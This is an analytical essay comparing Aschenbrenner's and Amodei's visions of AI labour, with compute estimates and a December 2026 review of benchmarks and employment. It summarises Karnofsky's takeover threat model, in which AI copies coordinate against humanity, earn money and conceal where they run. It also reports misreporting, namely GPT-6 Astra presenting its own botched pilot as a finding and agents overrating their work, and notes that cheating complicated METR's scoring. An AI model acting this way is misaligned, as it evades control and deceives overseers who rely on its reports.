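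Physical processes limit how much AI can speed up research. Cells grow at a fixed rate, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments must run in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. Suppose a medical project takes ten years, of which researchers spend eight thinking and two waiting for cells and patients. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 years. At a hundred times faster, it takes just under 2.1 years. The second tenfold increase saves less than nine months, and no further increase could bring the project below two years.

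A lack of data can also limit progress. Particle physicists have many clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a larger accelerator built sooner.

Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error grows tenfold every week, measuring the starting point ten times more precisely lets you predict only one week further ahead.

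People also impose limits, through laws, clinical-trial rules and reluctance to change their habits. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy a computation needs.

Amodei thinks these limits will at first constrain AI everywhere, but that it will gradually find ways around many of them, though never around physical laws. In the medical example, a new laboratory method that halved the waiting would save a year, which is more than was saved by increasing AI's speed from ten to a hundred times human speed.

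Biology is his main example. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if the field had many more talented researchers. He notes that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

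This evidence is suggestive but weaker than Amodei makes it sound. Scientists who have made one great discovery get better laboratories and more money, which helps them make the next. A list of famous discoveries that could have come earlier leaves out the ones that weren't possible until a particular instrument or result existed. His tenfold figure is an informed guess by someone who has worked in the field.

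The limits also differ in how much they depend on the AI's aims. Cells grow at the same speed whether the system is hostile or helpful, but trial rules and laws slow a system only if it obeys them or somebody forces it to. The list is therefore more reassuring about how fast science would change than about what a misaligned population could do.

### The arithmetic of copies

Aschenbrenner works out the size of the population in a footnote. Aschenbrenner assumes that by 2027 tens of millions of chips will be available, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's A100, and that an hour on each costs about $1. At the price of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, $1 bought about 33,000 tokens. "Tens of millions" has to mean about 30 million for his total to come out:

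30 million chips × $1 an hour × 33,000 tokens per dollar ≈ 1 trillion tokens an hour

He then uses his assumption that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour:

1 trillion ÷ 6,000 ≈ 167 million human-equivalents

He rounds this to 200 million, then halves it to 100 million in case the developer keeps half the chips for experiments. A human-equivalent here means the thinking of one person who never stops. A full-time employee works 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so 100 million human-equivalents would match about 420 million full-time employees. Running all the chips would cost $30 million an hour, or roughly $260 billion a year. That is about 18 cents for each hour of human-equivalent thought.

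Amodei reaches similar numbers, but he counts only the computers used to train the model, while Aschenbrenner counts the larger stock of chips that run models for users. Each million copies, running at 10 to 100 times human speed, would think as much as 10 to 100 million people. In his 2026 essay, Amodei asks readers to imagine "say, 50 million people" who can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. If each thinks ten times faster than we do, they would do as much thinking as 500 million people. But he chose 50 million for a thought experiment and doesn't derive it, so it isn't comparable to Aschenbrenner's estimate.

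A developer could also run fewer copies at a higher speed. Aschenbrenner cites a rule from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that a developer can replace k³ copies with one copy that runs k² times as fast. Going from 5 to 100 times human speed requires a k² of 20, so k is about 4.5 and each fast copy replaces about 90 slower ones. Aschenbrenner concludes that a developer could run about a million copies at 100 times human speed.

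That figure seems about five times too high. A million copies at that speed would do as much thinking as 100 million people, so trading copies for speed would not reduce the total, although under the rule it should. He appears to have started from 100 million copies already running at five times human speed, but his earlier calculation gave the equivalent of 100 million people, which is only 20 million such copies. Applying the rule to 20 million copies gives about 220,000. He also predicts that once automated researchers have found ways to make themselves faster, there will be 100 million of them running at 100 times human speed, the equivalent of 10 billion people.

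### Which assumptions matter most

The assumption about the number of chips has held up best. Analysts now usually count in equivalents of the H100, a later Nvidia chip that does roughly three times as much work as an A100. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put all the AI chips sold so far at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, or about 45 million A100-equivalents. Many companies share those chips, but the largest users are growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in autumn 2025 and used 44% of them to run models. It later calculated that the company's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. Two more years at that rate would give OpenAI over 50 million A100-equivalents, and more than 20 million of them would be running models if the share stayed the same. One company could therefore come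 close to Aschenbrenner's number by late 2027.

Google passed the trillion-token-an-hour mark earlier than expected. Fortune (2026) reported that it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, or about 4.4 trillion an hour, up from 480 trillion a month a year before. In July, Pichai said that the services through which other companies use Google's models were handling 22 billion tokens a minute, or 1.3 trillion an hour.

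At 6,000 tokens per human-hour, Google's token total in May would equal the thinking of more than 700 million people. This does not mean Google had gained 700 million researchers, because many of those tokens are text that a model only reads, and many of the rest go into short answers for people using a search engine. Token counts measure how much text the models process, and may greatly overstate how much work they do.

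The conversion from tokens to work is therefore the weakest step. In October 2025 Epoch AI tried it in two ways for OpenAI's GPT-5, which by its estimate produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. The first assumed that people think at 380 words a minute, which makes a working day worth about 240,000 tokens and gave OpenAI the equivalent of 80 million workers. The second used software tasks set by METR. GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what took a person an hour, which lowered the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range of 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

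The table below applies these alternatives to Aschenbrenner's calculation, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|
| None (30 million chips, 6,000 tokens per human-hour) | 167 million |
| Half the chips kept for experiments | 83 million |
| 10 million chips | 56 million |
| 30,000 tokens per human-hour (380 words a minute) | 33 million |
| 100,000 tokens per human-hour (GPT-5 at its most economical) | 10 million |
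| 1 million tokens per human-hour (GPT-5 at its least economical) | 1 million |
| Tokens 13 times cheaper | 2.2 billion |

Cutting the number of chips from 30 million to 10 million divides the total by three, but increasing the number of tokens an AI needs to do an hour's work can divide it by more than a hundred. Models that think for longer to get an answer right are better workers, but the same chips can run fewer of them. Unhobbling, which Aschenbrenner relies on to turn a chatbot into a colleague, can therefore reduce the number of workers.

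Price has the largest effect in the other direction. Aschenbrenner assumed that the best models would cost about the same per token in 2027 as in 2024, because efficiency gains would offset their greater size. But the cost of a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. A country of geniuses would need the newest and probably the most expensive model, so it could begin with fewer copies than Aschenbrenner's total. As the cost of running that model fell, the number of copies could grow more than tenfold in the first year without new chips.

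New chips would add to this. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, so an estimate based only on calculations per second can be very inaccurate.

The population can safely be put in the millions, since that estimate assumes nothing better than GPT-5's efficiency in 2025. Hundreds of millions is possible but depends on using little compute per token and few tokens for thinking. Neither number measures how well the workers would do their jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 none of six leading models met the organisation's standard for an employee on its own tasks.

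### Karnofsky's earlier calculation

Two years before Aschenbrenner's essay, Holden Karnofsky used similar arithmetic to argue that AI could overpower humanity without being superintelligent. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. He took figures from Cotra's report on transformative AI and supposed that the system arrives around 2036. Training it takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second:

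10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Training takes far more computing than running a copy, which is why the number is so large and why Amodei can get millions of copies from one training cluster.

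Karnofsky then asks readers to suppose that, for whatever reason, these systems cooperate to overthrow humanity. Each could earn as much as a well-paid engineer or trader and spend the money on computers to run more copies, until their numbers and their economy rivalled humanity's. People could switch off the servers, so the systems would first need somewhere safe to run. He suggests they might recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or make it look as if they still worked for the company that owned the machines.

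Karnofsky also answers two other objections. He argues that spreading AI among many companies and governments wouldn't create a balance of power if the systems were willing to side with one another against people. Warning signs might not help much either, since people in civil wars can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he made the same case about AIs no smarter than people.

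The essay makes a good case that a large enough population of ordinary AI remote workers could take over. Karnofsky says openly that it assumes they would want to. It also assumes that hundreds of millions of copies would all want this and manage to coordinate. He thinks anyone who accepts that AIs could take over should already be worried, before asking why they would want to. That seems right as a reason to investigate. But many governments keep an army that could overthrow them and never face a coup, so the ability to take over is weak evidence that a takeover is likely.

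### Yes-men on servers

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks current methods won't produce geniuses. In *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025), he predicted "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. He had been a straight-A student who could guess what his examiners would ask. When he began a PhD, he found he was a mediocre researcher, because he couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book and struggled to question what he had learned.

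Wolf concludes that a genius isn't a good student with more of the same ability. Einstein began with an assumption about the speed of light that defied common sense, and Copernicus contradicted nearly everything anyone could have taught him. AI developers measure progress with very hard questions that already have answers, the kind of test Wolf was good at. Kannegieter had doubted that exam results put models and people on one scale, and Wolf argues that they don't even sort people correctly. He repeated his prediction in an interview that June. *AI is more likely to create a generation of 'yes-men on servers'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he thought current systems were unlikely to make the discoveries some leading laboratories hoped for.

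Wolf and Amodei both use CRISPR as an example but draw opposite lessons from it. Amodei thinks the 25-year delay in recognizing that it could be used for gene editing shows that biology had too few clever people who could make connections. Wolf thinks it shows that progress depends on somebody asking whether a familiar thing might have an entirely different use. He also thinks training rewards models for the opposite habit. They agree that rare discoveries of this kind account for most scientific progress.

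Wolf's essay says that language models hadn't generated any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. This is now out of date, because Amodei reported in January 2026 that they were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. But Wolf had already expected AI to produce a more elegant proof than the best mathematicians had, and said that it wouldn't count. He also didn't count move 37, a famously original move that AlphaGo played against a human champion, because he thought an achievement on Einstein's level would be to invent the game of Go. Solving problems that people have already posed therefore can't refute his view. A model could refute it by passing the test he proposes, which is to ask the right questions about a recent discovery that it can't have read about.

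Wolf retells Amodei's idea as a "country of Einsteins", but Amodei's definition refers to Nobel Prize winners and doesn't clearly require an Einstein. Some laureates won by answering an old question. The makers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shared the 2024 chemistry prize for work on a problem that biologists had posed decades earlier. A population that only solved known problems at that level could still cure diseases, but it probably wouldn't greatly speed up the invention of new techniques, which Amodei claims AI could do.

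Wolf also conflates compliance with a lack of originality, but a model can have either without the other. A compliant model can still have original ideas when its user asks for them, and an employer could tell a thousand copies of it to assume that the textbook is wrong.

### A million copies of one researcher

Even if each copy can come up with original ideas, they might all come up with the same ones. People who trained in different laboratories usually approach a problem differently, but copies of one model have had exactly the same training, so a million of them working on one question could spend much of their time repeating each other.

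Aschenbrenner regards the copies' similarity as an advantage, because a company would have to train and onboard only one automated researcher before copying it, and the copies could learn from each other's experience. But he doesn't expect progress to grow in proportion to their number. He estimates that a million times more research effort would make AI research about ten times faster, and thinks this may be conservative. If speed depends on a fixed power of the number of researchers, his estimate implies a power of one sixth, so doubling the number makes research only about 12% faster. He attributes the diminishing returns mainly to a shortage of computing power for experiments, and duplicated ideas would be an additional reason.

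Several things can reduce the duplication. Language models generate text partly at random, so two copies don't always give the same answer. A manager could give each copy different papers to read, and Amodei's definition allows for groups of copies to be trained further in different ways. Amodei also thinks most of the big discoveries in biology don't depend on one another. If so, the copies could split into hundreds of groups, each working on a different problem. A large population is therefore more useful for working on many diseases at once than for finishing any one project sooner.

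### Whether "genius" is too modest

Other readers complain that Amodei's image is too tame. They doubt AI would stop at the level of a Nobel Prize winner, because a population of geniuses could start building something much smarter. Aschenbrenner expects this to happen. He thinks AI could go from matching the best researchers to being vastly smarter than any of them in about a year, and that the gap between AI and us might then resemble the gap between an adult and an elementary school child.

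Amodei foresaw the complaint and told those making it to "touch grass", internet slang for getting out more. He adds that the changes he describes are probably close to the most that society could absorb without extreme turbulence. That is a reason to want slower change, but it doesn't show that change will be slow. He makes a better argument in another note. He grants that powerful AI will probably help build more powerful AI, but expects this to matter less than people imagine because the other limits would hold back a superintelligence too.

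Amodei and his critics disagree about how many of those limits a much greater intelligence could get around. In the medical example, Amodei is right if the two years of waiting are fixed, but not if a sufficiently clever scientist could learn the same thing from a simulation in a week. He concedes that intelligence will eventually find ways around many limits, so the dispute is partly about whether that will take months or decades.

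In 2026 Amodei moved somewhat closer to his critics' views. He now describes the people in his imagined country as "much more capable" than any Nobel Prize winner, and he thinks AI may be only one or two years from building its own successors without human help.

### The worker and the country compared

| | Drop-in remote worker | Country of geniuses in a datacenter |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | A competent employee's | Above a Nobel Prize winner's in most fields |
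| Number | One for each hire | Millions of copies |
| Human comparison | A new colleague in a firm | The population of a state |
| What slows it down | Onboarding and the employer's trust | Experiments, missing data and laws |

Aschenbrenner and Amodei differ less than their images suggest. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine 100 million copies of Alec Radford, an unusually productive OpenAI researcher, which amounts to a country of geniuses. Amodei describes AI in medicine as a "virtual biologist" who tells people which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students. Such a biologist is in effect a remote worker of exceptional ability.

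The drop-in remote worker could arrive without the country of geniuses, or the reverse. Cheap, reliable agents might do the accounts of every company in the world while no model could match a Nobel Prize winner. Or a model might surpass every scientist alive but need so much computing power that its owner could afford to run only a few thousand copies. Drop-in workers would be enough to disrupt employment, and Karnofsky argues that enough of them could also be dangerous, but Amodei's hopes for medicine depend on models with the abilities of geniuses.

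The comparison with a firm or a state also affects which questions people ask. An employer considering a new hire asks whether it can do the job, what it costs and which accounts it needs, and can easily forget that a million other companies are hiring the same worker. A government looking at a new country asks how strong it is and whether it is hostile. But real countries govern themselves, while a company owns or rents the computers these geniuses would run on, decides what they work on and can stop paying for their electricity. Picturing the AI as a country assumes it is already independent of its owner, and whether it could become independent is one of the main things an argument about loss of control has to establish.

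## How much of the two descriptions AI met by December 2026

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both attached dates to their descriptions. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" or take much longer, so no delay could prove the forecast wrong. He and Anthropic were more definite when they addressed governments. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he wrote that AI would be comparable to a country of geniuses possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. A month later, in a summary of its advice to the White House, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, citing Amodei's much less definite essay. Aschenbrenner expected AGI by 2027 and wide automation of remote work in 2027 or 2028, so his forecasts have at least another year to come true.

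When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, declared that AGI had arrived, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, called Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The definitions in the two essays are specific enough to check part by part.

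| Image | Requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Uses a computer as an employee does | Partly met |
| Worker | Finishes weeks-long projects alone | Partly met, mainly in programming |
| Worker | Learns the job after joining | Mostly unmet |
| Worker (as AGI) | Can do essentially any remote job | Unmet |
| Country | Outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields | Met in mathematics, unproven in most others |
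| Country | Controls robots and laboratory equipment | Partly met |
| Country | Runs as millions of copies | Met |
| Country | Works at 10 to 100 times human speed | Partly met |
| Country | Copies cooperate on one project | Met for work that divides easily |

### Genius in mathematics

Amodei described a system that could prove unsolved theorems, and AI has now settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In November 2026 it produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every linear transformation of a space with infinitely many dimensions must map some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude constructed one that doesn't. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras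 (December 2026), in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that proof-checking software accepted a formal version of it.

Theoretical physics has had similar results. OpenAI's AI proved a result in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside an atomic nucleus. According to *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026), OpenAI hadn't released the 1,147-page written proof by mid-November, but physicists the company appointed had affirmed the computer-checked version. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing in less than three days. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, according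 to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Kannegieter's evidence in 2024 that language models couldn't reason included the best system's score of 43% on an earlier, easier test in the same series.

This seems clearly to be work at the level of a great mathematician. But Amodei's definition requires AI to be superior in most relevant fields, including biology, engineering and writing. A computer can't check a novel or a new drug step by step the way it can check a proof.

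METR has started to test models on uncheckable work. In one task, models had to design new evaluations that METR could use in its own research. In another, they scored philosophical arguments. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models scored arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth finding out, so these results fit Amodei's definition less well than they fit Wolf's view that AI can't ask good new questions. There are only a few such tasks, though, and the models are improving at them. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

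AI ability is uneven even among subjects where computers can check the answers. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but scored below Fable 5.1, an earlier version of Anthropic's model, on the index for software engineering.

### Copies, speed and a desk to work at

The number of AI workers has been the easiest part of the "country of geniuses" to achieve. Aschenbrenner's estimate of 167 million human-equivalents assumed that the best models of 2027 would still cost about as much as GPT-4 Turbo, or a dollar for 33,000 tokens. Mowshowitz says Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, or a dollar for 25,000. At that price, Aschenbrenner's calculation gives 125 million human-equivalents. His guess about price was therefore close, although a price includes the seller's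 profit.

The copies can also work together. In September 2026, AI agents took 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting its proof so that a computer can check every step. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself*, mentions this and OpenAI's figure that its coding agents were logging 3.1 workdays of effort for each workday of its human staff. A long proof suits many copies because it divides into lemmas they can handle separately. Projects that depend on one shared plan are a harder test of cooperation.

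Models write text much faster than people, but an agent also has to open files, wait for programs and correct its mistakes. According to METR, agents are typically "several times faster" than people on the software tasks they complete, which is below the 10 to 100 times in Amodei's definition. Using ordinary applications takes them longer. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and needed about 40 minutes per task. The previous OpenAI model scored 65.7% and needed about 75 minutes.

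That test also measures computer use, which both essays require. Astra can update customer records, format a legal document and fill in a US personal tax return, but it scored 72.6% on the test, and Amodei's standard was to do all this more skilfully than the most capable people in the world. Linford reports that independent evaluators have given Astra a robot arm to control, so AI's use of physical equipment is at the trial stage.

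### How long a project AI can finish

Aschenbrenner's worker spends weeks alone on a project and delivers it finished. METR's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, is the closest measurement of this. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do software tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures difficulty by human time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may spend only twenty minutes on a two-hour task.

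METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026 and includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, among them GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Two more doublings would bring it to four weeks by about July 2027, so on this measure Aschenbrenner's forecast looks good.

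There are several reasons not to rely on it too much. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Cheating has also complicated the scoring, and METR (2026) found that its result for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended heavily on how it treated the cheating. A 50% chance of success, the level METR usually reports first, would be poor for an employee. But the chance varies between tasks. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of around that length and always failed at another third. An employer who knew which tasks it could do could use it much more confidently than the 50% suggests.

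The largest problem is that METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. METR compares the person in its measurements to a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project, and says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Faisal reports that the author and investor Ramez Naam tried to measure the difference using data OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their staff's use of AI. Naam estimated that the horizon for real tasks at an 80% success rate was nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave about five hours and eleven hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

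Naam's comparison probably overstates the gap, because employees tend to give better models harder tasks, which would hold down the measured horizon even as the models improved. But OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, so there is a gap.

### Tests based on paid work

Other researchers test AI on work that somebody has already paid for. OpenAI's GDPval is the broadest of these tests, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built the tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience (*GDPVAL*). According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field compares the AI's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

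In September 2025 the best model won or tied 47% of these comparisons, as CoinGeek reported. By December of that year GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% (Arora 2025, *GDPVAL*). More recent rankings don't compare models with people. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of the test, ranks Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, but this is an Elo rating, which compares models only with one another.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index is far lower. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, web design and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* values them at more than $140,000 for over 6,000 hours of work, and Scale AI says the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and pays $200. Human evaluators count a project as automated if the AI's result is at least as good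 as the one a paid professional delivered.

The best system automated 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Less than a year later, in mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has since released better models. Fable 5 was allowed up to $150 of computing per project. If it used the full amount every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, several times what the median project pays, so a sensible employer would give it only the jobs it was likely to do well.

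AI matched professionals on most GDPval tasks but on very few Remote Labor Index projects. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work tested. GDPval tasks involve producing office documents, while many of the index's freelance projects need specialist software for video or three-dimensional design, and operating graphical software is still one of the agents' weakest skills. The index therefore exaggerates how badly AI would do in an accounts department. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even a high score on either test would not mean that AI could automate a whole profession, because the tasks are too self-contained.

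The index's results also cast doubt on using the time a task takes a person to measure how well AI can do remote work. Longer tasks are harder for AI in METR's software tests, but its success on the index doesn't fall as the human time rises. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could write down quickly. So we can't use a one-week time horizon in programming to predict how well an agent would do as an architect's assistant.

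Epoch AI came closer to testing an actual job by giving models some of its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks from the organisation's daily work, such as designing graphics and writing short research articles. Staff scored the results by the standards they apply to one another, with 100% meaning that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. In October 2026 the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with the two newest models included, and again none passed.

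When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them so little output that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor who read only the write-up could easily have believed it.

A newer test, ORGWorld, simulates nine-hour workdays in which duties change and the agent has to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). An employee who failed to complete three days' work in ten would soon lose the job, but the gap between the best model and most of the others suggests that models are gaining this ability quickly.

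### Reliability, and learning the job

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested models' reliability with 544 questions that people find easy but that some model had previously got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models think for longer helped much less with those than with text.

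The researchers chose questions that models had gotten wrong before, so 86% is probably lower than a model would score on typical office work. The difference between the two scores matters more, because a company that tries an agent once on each kind of task sees the higher score but gets the lower one when the same task recurs every week in a slightly different form.

Aschenbrenner's worker was supposed to catch its own errors, but the Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work. Results improved when a second agent reviewed each project as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. But AI reviewers tend to miss similar problems. The Center built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with human evaluators about older models. For two newer models, it accepted two to three times as many projects as people did, partly because checking a design properly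 requires opening it in the right software and inspecting it.

Agents are still poor at learning a job after they start, as the two tests of continual learning showed earlier in the year. Developers are working around this with better records. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when its context fills up and search its earlier messages, so it doesn't have to compress everything into one summary and lose details such as why a repair failed. In Patel's saxophone comparison, this gives the next student much better notes, and such notes could be enough for programming.

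### AI doing AI research

AI research is the job that matters most to Aschenbrenner's argument. In September 2026 Claude wrote over 90% of the code that Anthropic's staff contributed, according to a securities filing that Infobae (October 2026) covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Code per engineer per day was more than 45 times its 2024 level. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings behind that estimate, which is a reason for some caution about the exact number.

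A forty-five-fold increase in code doesn't mean that progress increased as much. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which, according to Newsroom America, concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence they had seen.

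Research could plausibly double in speed, but the work Claude leads wouldn't be enough to cause that. If people did 26% less of the work and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The rest of the speedup would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%, and there is some evidence that it does. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. That is a large gain, 1.8 times, from replacing one model with its successor, but one small pilot on one checkable task can't establish how much AI speeds up research in general.

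OpenAI also says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The evidence fits the word "intern", since the models write the code and run many of the experiments, while people still choose most of the questions. Aschenbrenner predicted automated researchers that would make progress ten times as fast. Nothing published so far comes near that, though the date he gave is still a year away.

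### Employment and the sonic boom

About 53% of the population used generative AI within three years of its public launch, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which is faster than the personal computer or the internet spread. But using a chatbot is different from hiring a worker. In a survey by Epoch AI and Ipsos, one in five workers said that AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, at 7.1%.

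Studies of employment disagree, partly because they cover different people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the largest US payroll company. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while older workers in the same jobs did much better. This fits the idea that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than experience, though some firms that hire young programmers had also overhired during the pandemic. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records. They found no significant effect on pay or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Their data end in 2024, so they cover chatbots and provide little evidence about agents.

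More recent figures show larger effects, but they were compiled less carefully. US companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, which uses data from the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may replace people without announcing it. The number is small for a country where employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Freelancers might feel the effects first, because clients can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work, and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours.

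None of this looks like the sudden jump in economic value that Aschenbrenner called a "sonic boom". That doesn't refute him, because he expected the jump to follow the drop-in worker, and no model has yet met that description. The first half of his prediction, that models would improve faster than companies could profit from them, describes 2026 fairly well.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) gives a better reason to doubt the second half. The study had experienced workers make over 60,000 evaluations of AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It looked for sudden jumps in ability on narrow groups of tasks and found little sign of them. AI had mostly improved gradually and on a wide range of tasks. Gradual improvement can still have sudden effects, because a person has to check and repair work that meets 65% of the required standard but may not be needed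 once it meets 100%. For example, when Fable 5.1 became good enough at making basic charts, Epoch AI's staff removed that task from the test and partly automated it in their daily work. But tasks reach this point at different times. Thousands of small jumps spread over several years would look to an economist like steady growth, and a boom would need a great many of them to happen at about the same time.

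### Which parts came first

Aschenbrenner's sequence runs from a competent colleague to an automated researcher and then to a superintelligence. In mathematics, AI skipped the first stage. It settled problems that the best mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, while still producing charts that Epoch's staff would have sent back. This partly resembles an outcome Aschenbrenner allowed for, in which models remain expert chatbots. But models have since gone well beyond chatbots, and they can program independently for a week, which is more than his critics expected.

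Amodei's essay gives no order in which the six properties of powerful AI would arrive, because it defines powerful AI as having all of them at once. In practice, the ability to run many copies came first, followed by genius in subjects where a computer can check the answer. Skill with ordinary software and the breadth his definition requires are still developing.

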